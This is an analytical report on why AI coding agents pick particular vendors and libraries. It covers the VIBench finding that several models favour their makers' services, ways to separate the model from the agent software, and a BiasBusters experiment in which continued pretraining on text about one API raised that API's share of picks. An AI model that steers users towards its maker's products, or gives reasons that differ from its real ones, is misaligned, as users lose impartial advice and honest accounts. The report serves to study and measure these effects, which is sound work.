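In direct generation, six of the ten models had a statistically significant positive bias after correction for multiple comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite had a significant negative bias. Google and Amazon therefore each had one model that overused the company's services and one that underused them, which is hard to reconcile with a simple company-wide policy of promoting them.

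All seven affiliated models that worked as agents had a significant positive bias. The score roughly doubled or more for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro because they used their makers' services much more often. GPT-5.4's bias rose only because the controls' use of Microsoft and OpenAI services fell from 27.2% to 19.9%, while its own use fell slightly, from 27.7% to 26.8%. That drop in the controls' use also accounts for about 7 of the 10 points by which GPT-5.4 Mini's bias increased. The agent runs had no gap-filling tasks, so the scores aren't fully comparable.

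Catal and colleagues also tested whether an agent might favour one company because it knows from the start that it has ten files to write. They asked three models to write all ten files in a single reply, without tools. With plain descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 79.0% of the four matched files as an agent but 43.2% in a single reply. Nova Pro's use of Amazon fell from 70.0% to 23.3%. Knowing the full list of files therefore can't explain most of the effect for those two models. GPT-5.4 Mini's results were closer, at 43.5% as an agent and 37.9% in a single reply.

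The researchers repeated the agent runs on different software, OpenAI's Agents SDK. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias barely changed, at +37.2 pp, and Nova Pro's fell to +22.9 pp. Qwen 3.6 Plus's small bias towards Alibaba disappeared, going from +3.3 to −0.9 pp.

### How the first choice spreads

A project's first file can affect the choice of vendor in unrelated files. In one log-search project, Nova Pro, DeepSeek and Grok all used Amazon for the four logging files. Nova Pro also used Amazon for all four unrelated jobs, while the two controls, DeepSeek and Grok, switched to other companies.

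Catal and colleagues took the runs in which a model chose its own maker's services for the first file, and measured what share of the four unrelated files also used them. The share was 90.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 66.1% for Nova Pro, 58.8% for GPT-5.4 and 51.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 77.8% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, but that model had chosen Alibaba for the first file in only nine runs.

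Many engineers stay with one company because it means one bill, one set of passwords and one support contract, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily biased. The researchers therefore compared the models with controls that had chosen the same company for the first file of the same scenario. In these matched runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 91.7% of the later files, against 45.2% for the controls. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 and Nova Pro also exceeded their controls, by 30 to 47 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to its controls, at 48.9% against 46.5%.

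A further experiment separates favouring the maker's services from a general tendency towards consistency. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro received a first file that already used Google, Amazon or Microsoft/OpenAI, and then wrote the rest. Of the unrelated files, 78.2% used the same vendor as the first file when that vendor was the model's own maker, compared with 50.3% when it was a competitor. When a model departed from the first file's vendor, it switched to its own maker's services 75.3% of the time.

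This is some of the best evidence in the study. Each of the three companies made one model and competed with the makers of the other two, so a general advantage for, say, Google's services should largely cancel out. The result also doesn't depend on how the three control models behave.

Planning could still explain some of this consistency, because an agent that has read the whole task list might choose a company for all ten files before writing the first. To check, the researchers had the same three models write one file per prompt, either with all ten tasks listed at the start or with each task revealed only when its turn came. Hiding the later tasks cut the share of unrelated files in which Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed with Google from 89.4% to 75.5%. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 Mini (87.0% and 87.2%) or Nova Pro (65.4% and 66.2%), so planning explains little of the consistency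 in any of the three models except Gemini, where it explains some.

### Listing the alternatives

Listing the options in the prompt did not consistently make the choice more balanced. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, bias in direct generation fell from +30.9 pp with a plain description to −3.5 pp with a list, but in agent runs the list made almost no difference (+39.3 and +39.1 pp). For Nova Pro, the list raised bias in direct generation from +4.9 to +16.8 pp but cut it in agent runs from +51.0 to +10.6 pp. Catal and colleagues report that none of the differences between prompt formats in direct generation was statistically significant, which is surprising given the 34-point swing for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

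For IBM and Alibaba models, most of the bias came from the list of services in the prompt. Qwen3 Coder Flash showed no measurable preference for Alibaba until the prompt mentioned Alibaba's services, and then had a bias of +9.2 percentage points. Without the list, models seldom suggested Alibaba or IBM, so there was little bias to measure.

The order of the list can matter almost as much as who made the model. VIBench rotates the order so that no company benefits, but in a separate test the researchers fixed the position of the maker's own services. Agents in OpenCode used those services 67.3% of the time when they came first and 30.2% when they came last. That 37-point gap is almost as large as Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall bias in agent runs, the highest of any model. In direct generation the effect had no consistent direction, and Nova Pro favoured the last option. Leaving the maker's services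 off the list reduced their use far more reliably than changing the order, to 0.7% among agents.

### How much the controls can bear

Models differ in their choices for many reasons, so a gap between an affiliated model and three controls may not come from the affiliation. To judge how large ordinary differences are, one can use Catal and colleagues' raw figures to apply the same subtraction to companies that a model has no tie to. In direct generation, Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google services 44.7% of the time, 16.5 points more than the controls. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small was 13.5 points above them. The gap of 18.8 points for Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash looks like much weaker evidence of favouritism when an Amazon model's gap is almost as large.

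The agent results hold up better. The most that any model exceeded the controls for another company's services was 7.1 points, for Qwen 3.6 Plus with the services of Microsoft and OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Nova Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all exceeded the controls by much more than that for their own makers' services, but GPT-5.4 did so by only 6.9 points. Qwen's 3.3-point gap for Alibaba is weak evidence of favouritism, because Nova Pro and Granite 4.0 H Small each exceeded the controls by 2.8 points for the same company.

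The study also has only three control models, and their choices differ. In direct generation, Grok used Google services 18.9% of the time and Mistral 33.7%. The study's confidence intervals account for variation between prompts or runs, but not for uncertainty about which models should serve as controls. To see how much the choice matters, Catal and colleagues recalculated every score with each of the seven possible combinations of one, two or three controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias in agent runs ranged from +29.6 to +53.6 pp, and Nova Pro's from +24.8 to +40.1 pp. Every significant positive result stayed positive, though Granite 4.0 H Small's fell as low as +0.3 pp. Gemini 2.5 Pro's negative bias in direct generation became positive with one combination.

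The controls may also be biased towards other companies' services, because developers sometimes train a model partly on text from a competitor's model. A control trained on GPT's answers, for example, might recommend OpenAI's services more often, which would raise the baseline and make the GPT models look less biased than they are.

Another problem can have the opposite effect and make affiliated models look more biased. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which make the controls, sell access to their own models, and several of VIBench's tasks, such as summarising text, can be done by calling a language model. A control that favours its own maker for these tasks would use the five benchmarked companies less often, which lowers the baseline. It could also seem quicker to abandon the vendor in the first file, since a language model can do many of the unrelated jobs.

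Even where affiliation explains a gap, the model's choice may still be good for the user. Catal and colleagues acknowledge that the services differ in popularity, maturity and exact function. The controls should correct for differences that influence every model equally, but they can't correct for a model being unusually good at using its own maker's services. If Gemini writes better code for Google's services than for Amazon's, choosing Google could be sensible. VIBench measures only whose services appear in the code, so it can't show whether that choice was sensible.

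The tie between OpenAI and Microsoft is looser than common ownership, and the two companies changed the terms of their partnership during the study. When they are counted separately, GPT-5.4's bias in agent runs was +2.3 pp towards OpenAI's own services, with an interval that includes zero, and +4.6 pp towards Microsoft's Azure. GPT-5.4 Mini did favour OpenAI's own services, by 15.0 pp.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to help draft tasks and refine the keyword rules, but the study tested no Claude model, so its results can't show whether Claude Code's preference for Stripe or Vercel is a bias, or whether Claude favours Anthropic's products. Catal and colleagues measured what the code contained, and they caution against treating the results as evidence of intent or even as proof that affiliation caused the choices.

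### What the makers say their models should do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on this subject. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its public guide to model behaviour, forbids its models to pursue goals beyond those that follow from their instructions and the Spec itself, including "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". In one example, a user on the free plan asks about upgrading but is short of money and needs only quick coding hints and help with emails. The approved answer is that the free plan may well be enough.

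That rule is about goals, so a model can follow it to the letter but violate its spirit by adding OpenAI's paid services to a project out of habit, without trying to earn OpenAI money. A more relevant sentence in the same passage says that OpenAI wants its models to avoid steering users towards paid options unless this clearly suits the user's own goals and circumstances. The example concerns subscriptions, but the same reasoning would apply to a paid API that an agent installs without asking.

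OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, sets out five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Choosing a product for OpenAI's benefit would conflict with that value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new editions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, but Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes the company's statement that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

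*Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes Claude as "central to Anthropic's commercial success", and the company considers that success central to its mission. Anthropic wants Claude to take account of legal, financial or reputational harm that Claude's own behaviour could cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising or helping people. How to balance those interests is still debated, and Mowshowitz examines this among other questions in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic uses the constitution in training but warns in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

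Neither company's rules apply to Google's or Amazon's models, which had the largest biases in VIBench.

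## Separating the agent's software from the model

Catal and colleagues ran their models in OpenCode, which belongs to none of the companies they compared. Programmers often use a model inside its maker's own product, where the software could also steer the agent. A survey of Claude Code or Codex therefore measures the model and the software together, and further experiments are needed to separate their effects.

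### Swapping the model and the software

An investigator can run the same model in different agent software, then run a different model in the original software. Suppose model A, running in its maker's software, picks Marlstone, an invented vendor, for 80% of new projects. The made-up figures below show what results the swaps would give under three explanations.

| Combination | Preference is in model A's weights | Preference is in the software | Preference needs both |
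|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, its maker's software | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model A, other software | 78% | 30% | 30% |
| Model B, model A's software | 31% | 79% | 30% |
| Model B, other software | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A survey of the finished product provides only the top row, which is the same in every column. The results in the last column could occur if the maker trained model A inside this software and model A learned to use a Marlstone tool that model B ignores.

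Catal and colleagues tried a version of the software swap by repeating their agent runs in a second runtime, where Gemini 2.5 Flash kept nearly all of its bias. The best data on the model swap come from Amplifying, which gave the same requests to five Claude models in Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Opus 4.6 did a third of the time. Both ran in February, so the difference probably comes from the models.

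The bigger change is harder to attribute to either the model or the agent's software. Custom code rose from 13.7% of picks for Opus 4.6 to 20.5% for Opus 4.8, and Amplifying credits the newer generation of models. But the three older models ran in February and the two newer ones in June, so a change to Claude Code between those runs could have caused the same increase.

Amplifying also compared the two newer models with each other on 248 shared requests. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed 95% of the time on whether to use a vendor and 80% of the time on the exact product. Some of that disagreement must be chance, since Claude Code often changes its pick when the same model repeats a request. Swapping models is therefore evidence that the model affects the picks only if they change more than they do when the same model repeats the requests.

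### Three agents, one request

Comparisons of rival agents usually change the software and the model at the same time. Ong compared Claude Code running Opus 4.6 with Codex running GPT-5.3. Ong calls the agent "the only variable", but that variable includes the model, the prompt, the tools and the sandbox. The two agents had the same top pick in seven categories. In six, it was writing the feature themselves instead of using a product, and in the seventh it was Grafana, for collecting logs.

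Armature, a firm that sells growth services to makers of developer tools, ran a much larger comparison of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) reports 16,893 sessions in 75 repositories, but also gives the number of codebases as 51. The requests had 1,163 variations and imitated four kinds of user, from beginners who only describe a symptom to corporate engineers with compliance rules. One copy of Gemini 3.7 Flash played the user, and another checked the sessions and identified the product the agent chose.

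All three agents chose the same vendor in 42% of cases. Asked for a voice agent, for example, Claude Code used Twilio, Codex used OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor used Vapi. Chance alone probably doesn't explain so much disagreement, because three repeats of one Claude model matched in 73% of cases in Ong and Vikati's survey. The comparison is rough, because the requests were different and a simulated user who says something different each time adds variation. Armature published only 5,292 of the sessions, just under a third, so its percentages depend on which ones it kept.

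Claude Code searched the web in about 30% of sessions, Cursor in 67% and Codex in 94%. Claude Code's rate rose towards 80% in fields where its training data was thinner. What an agent reads can decide which product it chooses. Agents regularly chose Postmark over Mailgun, a rival email service, when they saw "1-day retention" in the description of Mailgun's free plan.

Pinggy suggests that search habits explain part of the disagreement. That is plausible, but the agents also run different models, and the tendency to search may itself come from a model's weights. Switching search off in all three agents would show whether agreement rises above 42%. Cursor can run models from several makers, so an investigator could also run the same Claude model in Cursor and Claude Code and see whether the picks still differ.

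### Removing one channel at a time

If swapping the agent's software changes its picks, the investigator can find the part responsible by starting with the complete agent and removing one part at a time. The investigator removes the system prompt, runs the requests and restores the prompt, then repeats this for the connectors, web search, preinstalled packages and project instructions. If removing a part changes the picks, that part is responsible.

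Deleting the whole system prompt can leave the agent unable to use its tools properly, which would change its picks for reasons unrelated to what the prompt says about products. Deleting only the sentences about products, or substituting a short neutral prompt, is safer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in how often the agent picks a product, at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison needs nearly 100 runs in each condition. At the pace of Ong and Vikati's survey, these runs would take about five hours of agent time.

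Removal can also miss a channel that has a duplicate. If a connector and an instruction file both point to Marlstone, removing either one may change nothing. A second series that starts from a bare agent and adds one channel at a time solves this problem.

Even then, it may not be possible to remove everything from a maker's product. Published prompts, leaked code and documentation show what each channel contains, but measuring how much the contents matter requires removing them.

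### System prompts and official guides

In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong examined system prompts extracted from Claude Code and Codex and found no framework preferences in either. Claude Code's prompt tells the agent to follow the project's existing code and never to assume that a library is available. An empty project has no code to follow, so Ong concludes that the model's training determines the choice.

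The missing names rule out the simplest explanation, but Ong's other argument is weaker. Rewording a request usually left the top pick unchanged, which Ong takes as a sign that the picks come from training data. But all of those requests went through Claude Code, and the picks would have been just as stable if something else in the software had caused them.

A prompt can also favour its maker without naming a framework. For example, a line telling the agent to use the maker's newest model for any AI feature would raise the maker's share of jobs such as summarising text. VIBench would not detect the effect of such a line, because its agents ran outside their makers' products. Anyone testing Codex or Claude Code for this favouritism should therefore search the current prompt for the maker's models as well as for frameworks and databases.

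Makers also recommend products in their advice to developers. Ong reports that OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 suggests Next.js, React, Tailwind, shadcn/ui, Zustand and Radix Themes for building web interfaces. This is a mild declared default, since anyone can read the guide and developers can use other products instead. The guide affects a session only if someone copies its advice into a prompt or starter project.

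Such a list may reflect the model's habits more than it causes them. Ong quotes Boris Cherny, the founding engineer of Claude Code, as saying that his team built the program with "a stack the model was already fluent in". A maker could recommend tools for the same reason.

### Preapproved documentation and connectors

After Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, Ong and Vikati searched it for vendor names. In *Claude Code's Leak*, they report finding 89 preapproved entries for websites, mostly documentation, that the agent can fetch without the user supplying an address. The agent can therefore read those vendors' pages while it compares products.

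Ong and Vikati say that none of the special treatment they found changes which tools Claude recommends. They had read the code but not tested its effect on picks. Amplifying's figures for Fable 5 largely support them. In the Next.js project, Fable 5 chose Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once, although only Prisma's site is on the list. The list also includes Jest, a testing tool, and Redux, which keeps track of a web page's data, but Fable 5 picked neither. It picked their unlisted rivals, Vitest and Zustand, 34 and 14 times.

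Preapproval doesn't guarantee a vendor anything. It could still help a little, since nobody knows how Prisma would have done if it weren't on the list. But if Claude Code looks things up in only 30% of sessions, the list may rarely have any effect.

The leaked code also contains connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents access to tools from outside services. Anthropic's servers handle the connection for at least six of them: Slack, Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar, PubMed and BigQuery. The user signs in on Anthropic's website and has no software to install or keys to manage. If BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, is already connected when someone asks for data analysis, the agent could be more likely to use it. A researcher can test this by repeating the request with BigQuery disconnected, then again with a competitor connected in its place.

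Claude Code uses a separate list of 489 tool names only for display. It shortens those tools' output on screen and prints other tools' output in full. This may influence which connectors people keep, but it gives the model no reason to choose one vendor over another.

### Instruction files and skills

A project's own files can settle the choice before the user types anything. Ong's example is a single line in a guidance file, "Use Zustand for state", which leaves the agent little to decide. Skills, which are packages of instructions that the agent can load when a task seems to call for them, work in a similar way, and vendors have started to write their own. Vercel publishes one with more than 40 rules for React projects, and programmers can install it in Claude Code, Codex or Cursor with one command. Supabase and Microsoft's Azure publish skills too.

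A skill can favour a vendor that didn't write it. *Deploy a Small Stateful Web App*, a skill on a personal website, tells an agent to use Cloudflare Workers to run the app and Cloudflare D1 to store its data. An agent that follows it will use Cloudflare, whichever platform the model would otherwise default to.

This channel is easy to test because the files are visible. The investigator deletes the guidance file, uninstalls the skills and repeats the request. It is harder to establish who wrote the line about Zustand, since, as noted earlier, an agent may have added it.

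### What the sandbox already contains

Claude Code normally runs on the programmer's own computer, with whatever that person has installed. Codex can run in a cloud sandbox that OpenAI has set up in advance. According to Ong, the sandbox includes TypeScript, several Python tools, and client libraries for PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite, and its network access is switched off while the agent works.

This sandbox already has the software an agent needs to connect to PostgreSQL. If the agent prefers a database whose client library is missing, the installation may fail, and the agent may then fall back on PostgreSQL or write something itself. Ong calls these influences "nudges" and has not measured their effect. One could measure it by adding a MongoDB client to the sandbox, or removing the PostgreSQL one, and counting the database picks again. Armature took a simpler precaution, rotating its sessions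 among three sandbox providers so that no single provider's setup would dominate the results.

### Accounts that only a person can open

An agent can't set up some services, however good its tools are. When Amplifying asked Fable 5 to add a login system to the browser app, the agent wrote its own and explained that Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". It arranged the code so that the user could switch to Supabase later by replacing one file. Amplifying concludes that the signup requirement alone kept the agent from choosing Supabase.

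A single explanation from a model is weak evidence, because models don't always give the real reason for what they do. The wider results suggest that signup matters in only some categories. In the Next.js project, Fable 5 recommended Better Auth (a login library that needs no outside service or API keys) five times and Clerk (a hosted login service) only once. Stripe also requires an account, but it was still chosen every time for payments. An agent can write a basic login system in a few minutes but can't build its own connection to the card networks, so for payments it has to use a service that requires signup.

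The direct test is to give the agent working Supabase keys at the start and see whether it still builds its own login system. Vendors can also remove the obstacle. Cloudflare now lets anyone deploy an app for 60 minutes without an account, and Willison (2026) tested this successfully by having GPT-5.5 in Codex build a small app. Agents could choose Cloudflare more often as a result, without any change to the model or the agent software. Obstacles like these may create a lasting preference if they also occur in training.

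### Dots and OpenAI's own hosting

The clearest product-level default is in Dots, the AI assistants that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026 (Fried, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, 2026). They run on the GPT-6 Astra model, and each has its own cloud computer (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026).

Amplifying (2026) gave the same app request to Dots and to Muse, Meta's competing agent. Dots published its app through ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI's own hosting service, which Amplifying says runs on Cloudflare. Muse built local servers and tried to open tunnels to them from the internet, but didn't finish making its apps public. Dots's default hosting therefore helps users by giving them a working address.

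OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026) state that OpenAI hosts the published site, and mention "third-party hosting providers" without naming any. The help article *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* doesn't name Cloudflare either, so a user who reads both won't learn whose servers the site runs on. OpenAI has announced other work with Cloudflare and says that developers can run the Codex harness in Cloudflare's sandboxes, but that is a different product.

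The help article also shows how the default can tie a project to the platform. Hosting comes with the Plus and Pro subscriptions, and each site's database can hold up to 10 GB. Users can ask Codex to export the source code, but there is no built-in way to back up the database and uploaded files together and restore them to a new site.

The product supplies a publishing service, and using it is the easiest way to finish the job, so none of this shows that GPT-6 Astra's weights are biased towards OpenAI's hosting. In VIBench, the older GPT-5.4 showed no significant bias towards OpenAI's services when it ran in OpenCode. Running GPT-6 Astra in software without ChatGPT Sites would show whether the newer model is biased.

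### A registered test of configuration

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) describes a plan to test several of these channels in Claude Code and Codex. Lulla and Zhang registered their nine hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so they can't choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. Their main outcome is whether the agent installs an outside library ("buy") or writes the code itself ("build").

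The agents will work on five projects, including a web server and a simple message broker, each in five stages and in both Python and JavaScript. In the main comparison, a session has no guidance file, a file with instructions to prefer existing libraries, or a file with instructions to prefer custom code. Other conditions deliver the same advice through a skill, add an MCP tool that searches for packages, replace a preference with a ban, or list approved or forbidden libraries drawn from the five most downloaded packages for each job.

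Lulla and Zhang will also check whether agents tell the user what they have installed:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|\text{disclosed} \cap \text{used}|}{|\text{used}|}$$

An agent that uses four new libraries and mentions three of them scores 0.75. Scores are expected to fall below 1 even when the guidance file asks for a complete list.

The plan allows only one session for each combination of conditions, which is a weakness. To test whether one is enough, the researchers will first run one project five times without any added configuration. If all five runs agree on build or buy in fewer than 80% of cases, every combination will get three sessions. This standard is demanding, because an agent that makes the same choice 95% of the time would produce five matching runs in only about 77% of cases.

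The experiment can show whether a guidance file or a skill changes what Claude Code does. But Claude Code and Codex each run their own maker's model, so any remaining difference between them could come from the model or the software. Lulla and Zhang suggest repeating the tests in Aider or Cline, open-source agents that accept models from many makers. The same Claude and GPT models could then run in both agents, with the same guidance files and starting code.

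## Tracing a preference to pretraining data

A preference that persists when the agent software changes probably comes from the model's weights, and pretraining is the first place to look for its origin. Model makers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't count how often each library appears in it. They can instead train a small open model further and see whether its picks change, or compare a finished model's picks with other signs of a library's popularity.

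### How a majority becomes a default

The usual explanation is frequency. Ong calls training data "the biggest driver" of what agents pick. As explained earlier, always taking the most likely continuation turns a 60% majority into a pick every time. Most agents sample instead, so the size of the effect depends on the temperature. For two libraries to which the model gives probabilities p_A and p_B, the chance of picking A at temperature T is:

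$$q_A = \frac{p_A^{1/T}}{p_A^{1/T} + p_B^{1/T}}$$

With a 60:40 split, the model picks A 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5, 88% at 0.2 and 98% at 0.1. Another setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens before sampling, which can remove minor libraries altogether.

Once a file has imported Drizzle, nearly all the code that could sensibly follow also uses Drizzle, so the agent makes the 60:40 choice between Drizzle and Prisma once per project instead of once per file. Each project therefore uses one library throughout, but an agent sampling at a temperature of 1 would still build about four projects in ten with Prisma.

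These two effects are too weak to explain the most extreme results. Four of the eight models that Twist and colleagues tested ran at a default temperature of 1, where sampling doesn't increase the most likely library's advantage, and all four used SQLAlchemy in every database project. They must have given it a probability close to 100%. For distributed computing, which spreads a job over many machines, Qwen-2.5-Coder used the library Ray in all 100 of its responses, while Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B used Dask in all of theirs. These models had default temperatures of 0.6 or 0.7, which would turn a 60:40 split into only about 65:35. A model at those settings has to give a library a probability of roughly 95% before the temperature adjustment to pick it 99 times in 100.

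Part of the explanation may be that a library's popularity in the context of the prompt matters more than its overall popularity. A model predicts the next token from everything in its prompt, and a library with 60% of all tutorials might have 95% of those that combine Next.js, TypeScript and PostgreSQL. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can also make a model's choices less varied. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on data with known splits, say 60:40 and 80:20, and count how often they pick each library. Without such a test, the claim that 60% of the data leads to 99% of the picks is a conjecture.

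### Feeding a model text about one product

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a causal test in *BiasBusters*. They gave a model a request and the descriptions of five APIs that could all handle it, and the model called one. They built ten such groups of APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI, for jobs such as weather forecasting and translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Because models tend to favour whatever comes first in a list, the researchers ran every request five times, rotating the list between runs.

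They measured bias as the distance from an equal split:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

K is the number of APIs and P_i is the share of picks that API i receives. The result is the fraction of picks that would have to move to make the shares equal, so it ranges from 0 to 0.8 with five APIs. Seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. An equal split is a more reasonable baseline here than it would be for databases, because the researchers chose APIs that do the same job.

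For the training experiment, the researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and an API that it almost never chose, an API-Ninjas service that identifies the language of a text. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 3.5 million tokens of prose about this API, in styles such as blog notes, release notes and troubleshooting checklists. Each document named the API repeatedly and included its description, either word for word or paraphrased. The researchers then continued Qwen's pretraining on this text and tested it at three points along the way, with 500 runs each time.

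The API's share of picks rose from 0.6% (3 of 500) to 12.2% after a third of the text, stayed there after two thirds, and finished at 12.8% (64 of 500). That increase is far too large to be luck, but the final share was still well below the 20% the API would get from an equal split.

The amount of training text is hard to compare with ordinary publicity. It was tiny next to the trillions of tokens in a normal pretraining run, but all of it concerned one API and the model was trained on it last. The early plateau could mean that more exposure soon stops making a difference, or it could result from the training schedule, which made updates smaller as the run went on and so gave later documents less influence.

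Blankenstein and colleagues report no control run in which the model was trained on the same amount of text about something else. Further training of any kind might have weakened Qwen's existing preferences and led it to choose a previously neglected API more often. The menu also repeated the API's description, so Qwen may simply have favoured familiar wording. A coding agent in an empty project has to recall a product without a menu. Exposure could matter more there, but the experiment doesn't test this.

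When a model can read API descriptions, they seem to matter more than the names. Replacing the names with random strings changed the model's choices less than scrambling the descriptions did. The best predictor of a choice was how closely the description resembled the request, though all the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Sampling settings made little difference. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2 reduced its combined score for bias towards particular APIs and list positions only from 0.350 to 0.285.

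The proposed remedy separates judging the options from choosing one. A smaller model lists the APIs that can do the job, and a program picks one from that list at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the combined score from 0.380 to 0.094. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable API, but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones.

Choosing at random makes sense for weather forecasts, where each call is separate and any provider will do. Databases that can all store the same data still differ in price, upkeep and how well the team knows them, so few programmers would want a random one. The method also needs a list of candidates, and a coding agent that writes the list from memory will leave out the same obscure products it would never have picked.

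### Better results with popular tools

A model may also favour what appears often in its pretraining data because it is better at using it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in each of nine languages. DeepSeek-V3 solved 79.8% at the first attempt in Python, but only 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket, both of which have few users. Most of its failures in those two languages were programs that did not compile. The ranking doesn't follow popularity exactly, since DeepSeek did better in Go (76.8%) and Rust (71.2%) than in C (67.8%), which is more widely used than either.

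They also had three coding assistants build 17 applications with each of six combinations of frameworks. The experimenter wrote no code and only pasted error messages back into the chat. Applications built with Django, or with React and Express, usually worked within three attempts. Those built with Svelte and FastAPI, or with SolidJS and the Rust framework Actix Web, often needed more than five or never worked. Current popularity can't be the whole reason, because FastAPI has slightly more GitHub stars than Django in the researchers' table. The experiment can't show how much Django benefits from being much older, and so more written about, and how much from being a single package whose parts already fit together.

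Every prompt named the framework or language to use, so the results measure how well the assistants work with a given product, not which one they would choose. Gu and colleagues write that the models favoured Python and JavaScript even where Go or Rust would suit the job better, but this design can't establish that. The results do show that unusual choices led to more failed attempts. If an agent picks Django because it can make Django work, the preference may have come from Django's frequency in the pretraining data and still be good for the user.

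### Picks that frequency doesn't explain

Models do not simply reproduce market share when they choose a cloud platform. Zhang and colleagues cite a market report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%. In the hosting code written by the seven models they studied, Amazon's share was just over 30% and Azure's was 2%. A winner-takes-all effect does not obviously explain the difference either, because Amazon's share of the code was about the same as its share of the market.

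Despite the mismatch, frequency in the training data could still explain the preference, though the researchers could not inspect that data. Market share measures spending, and much of Azure's may come from large companies that keep their code private. Azure could therefore have a large market share and still be scarce in public Python projects, the kind of code requested in the test.

Redux, a long-established tool for keeping track of a web page's data, is a different kind of exception. In Ong and Vikati's February survey, Claude Code mentioned it 23 times in answers about that job but never made it the primary pick, choosing Zustand 57 times out of 88. LaunchDarkly, which sells feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), received 17 of 80 picks in February. In July it received none of Fable 5's 45 picks, although Amplifying found it mentioned in 38% of those answers.

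The models brought up both products themselves, so ignorance can't explain these results. Frequency alone is also unlikely to explain the Redux result, since Redux is several years older than Zustand and probably appears in much more public code. The training data could still explain it if recent articles tend to mention Redux only to recommend something lighter, because a model trained on them would learn to do the same. When the agent passed over LaunchDarkly, it mainly wrote its own code instead, so that result has less to do with rival brands.

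The comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 seems to be the cleanest, because both models have training data that runs to January 2026. They agreed more often on whether to use a vendor (95%) than on the exact product (80%), and Amplifying concludes from this that training data doesn't determine the choice of brand. But Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with itself only 79% of the time in Ong and Vikati's repeated requests, so 80% agreement between two different models is unremarkable. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the requests differed and the 80% compares each model's most common pick over several runs, which should remove some of the noise.

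Individual examples don't show whether a preference comes from pretraining data. When asked which feature-flag service to use, Fable 5 chose PostHog nine times out of nine, while Opus 4.8 chose PostHog five times, LaunchDarkly three times and Statsig once. Two models with identical preferences would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Even if the difference is real, the models' shared cutoff date means only that the newest text in their data is equally recent. They could still have been pretrained on different mixtures of text or trained differently afterwards.

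### Drizzle, Prisma and the cutoff date

Newer Claude models sometimes prefer newer libraries. Amplifying's *Drizzle* dates Prisma to 2019 and Drizzle to 2022. Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma for 79% of its JavaScript database picks, Opus 4.5 chose Drizzle for 60%, and Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. Given the survey's totals, Drizzle therefore received 3 of 14 picks, then 9 of 15, then 15 of 15. The samples are small, but a change that large would almost never happen by chance. Amplifying also reports that in Python, Celery, an older tool for running background jobs, fell from 100% of picks with Sonnet 4.5 to none with Opus 4.6.

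Ong attributes these shifts to fresher training data, but Amplifying's July report gives all three models the same cutoff, August 2025. The models also ran in the same version of Claude Code, so the software is an unlikely cause. Anthropic may have given recent text more weight in the later models, or changed their post-training. Sonnet and Opus are separate model lines, which could explain the first part of the shift but not the move from 60% to 100% between two Opus models.

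The pattern has exceptions. Fable 5, which has a later cutoff, went back from SQLModel to the older SQLAlchemy. The models that Twist and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, used pandas, a data-analysis library from 2010, in 58% of their benchmark tasks. They never used Polars, a 2020 alternative that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast as pandas. A library may need several years of public use before models start to choose it.

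### Asking in Chinese

Ong and Vikati found that translating a request from English to Chinese changed agents' picks more than repeating it did. They sent every request from a US internet address and ran both versions in the same software, so language was the only intended difference. Kimi had no web tools, so its picks for the Chinese requests can't have come from a search. A model evidently doesn't apply one fixed ranking of vendors to everyone.

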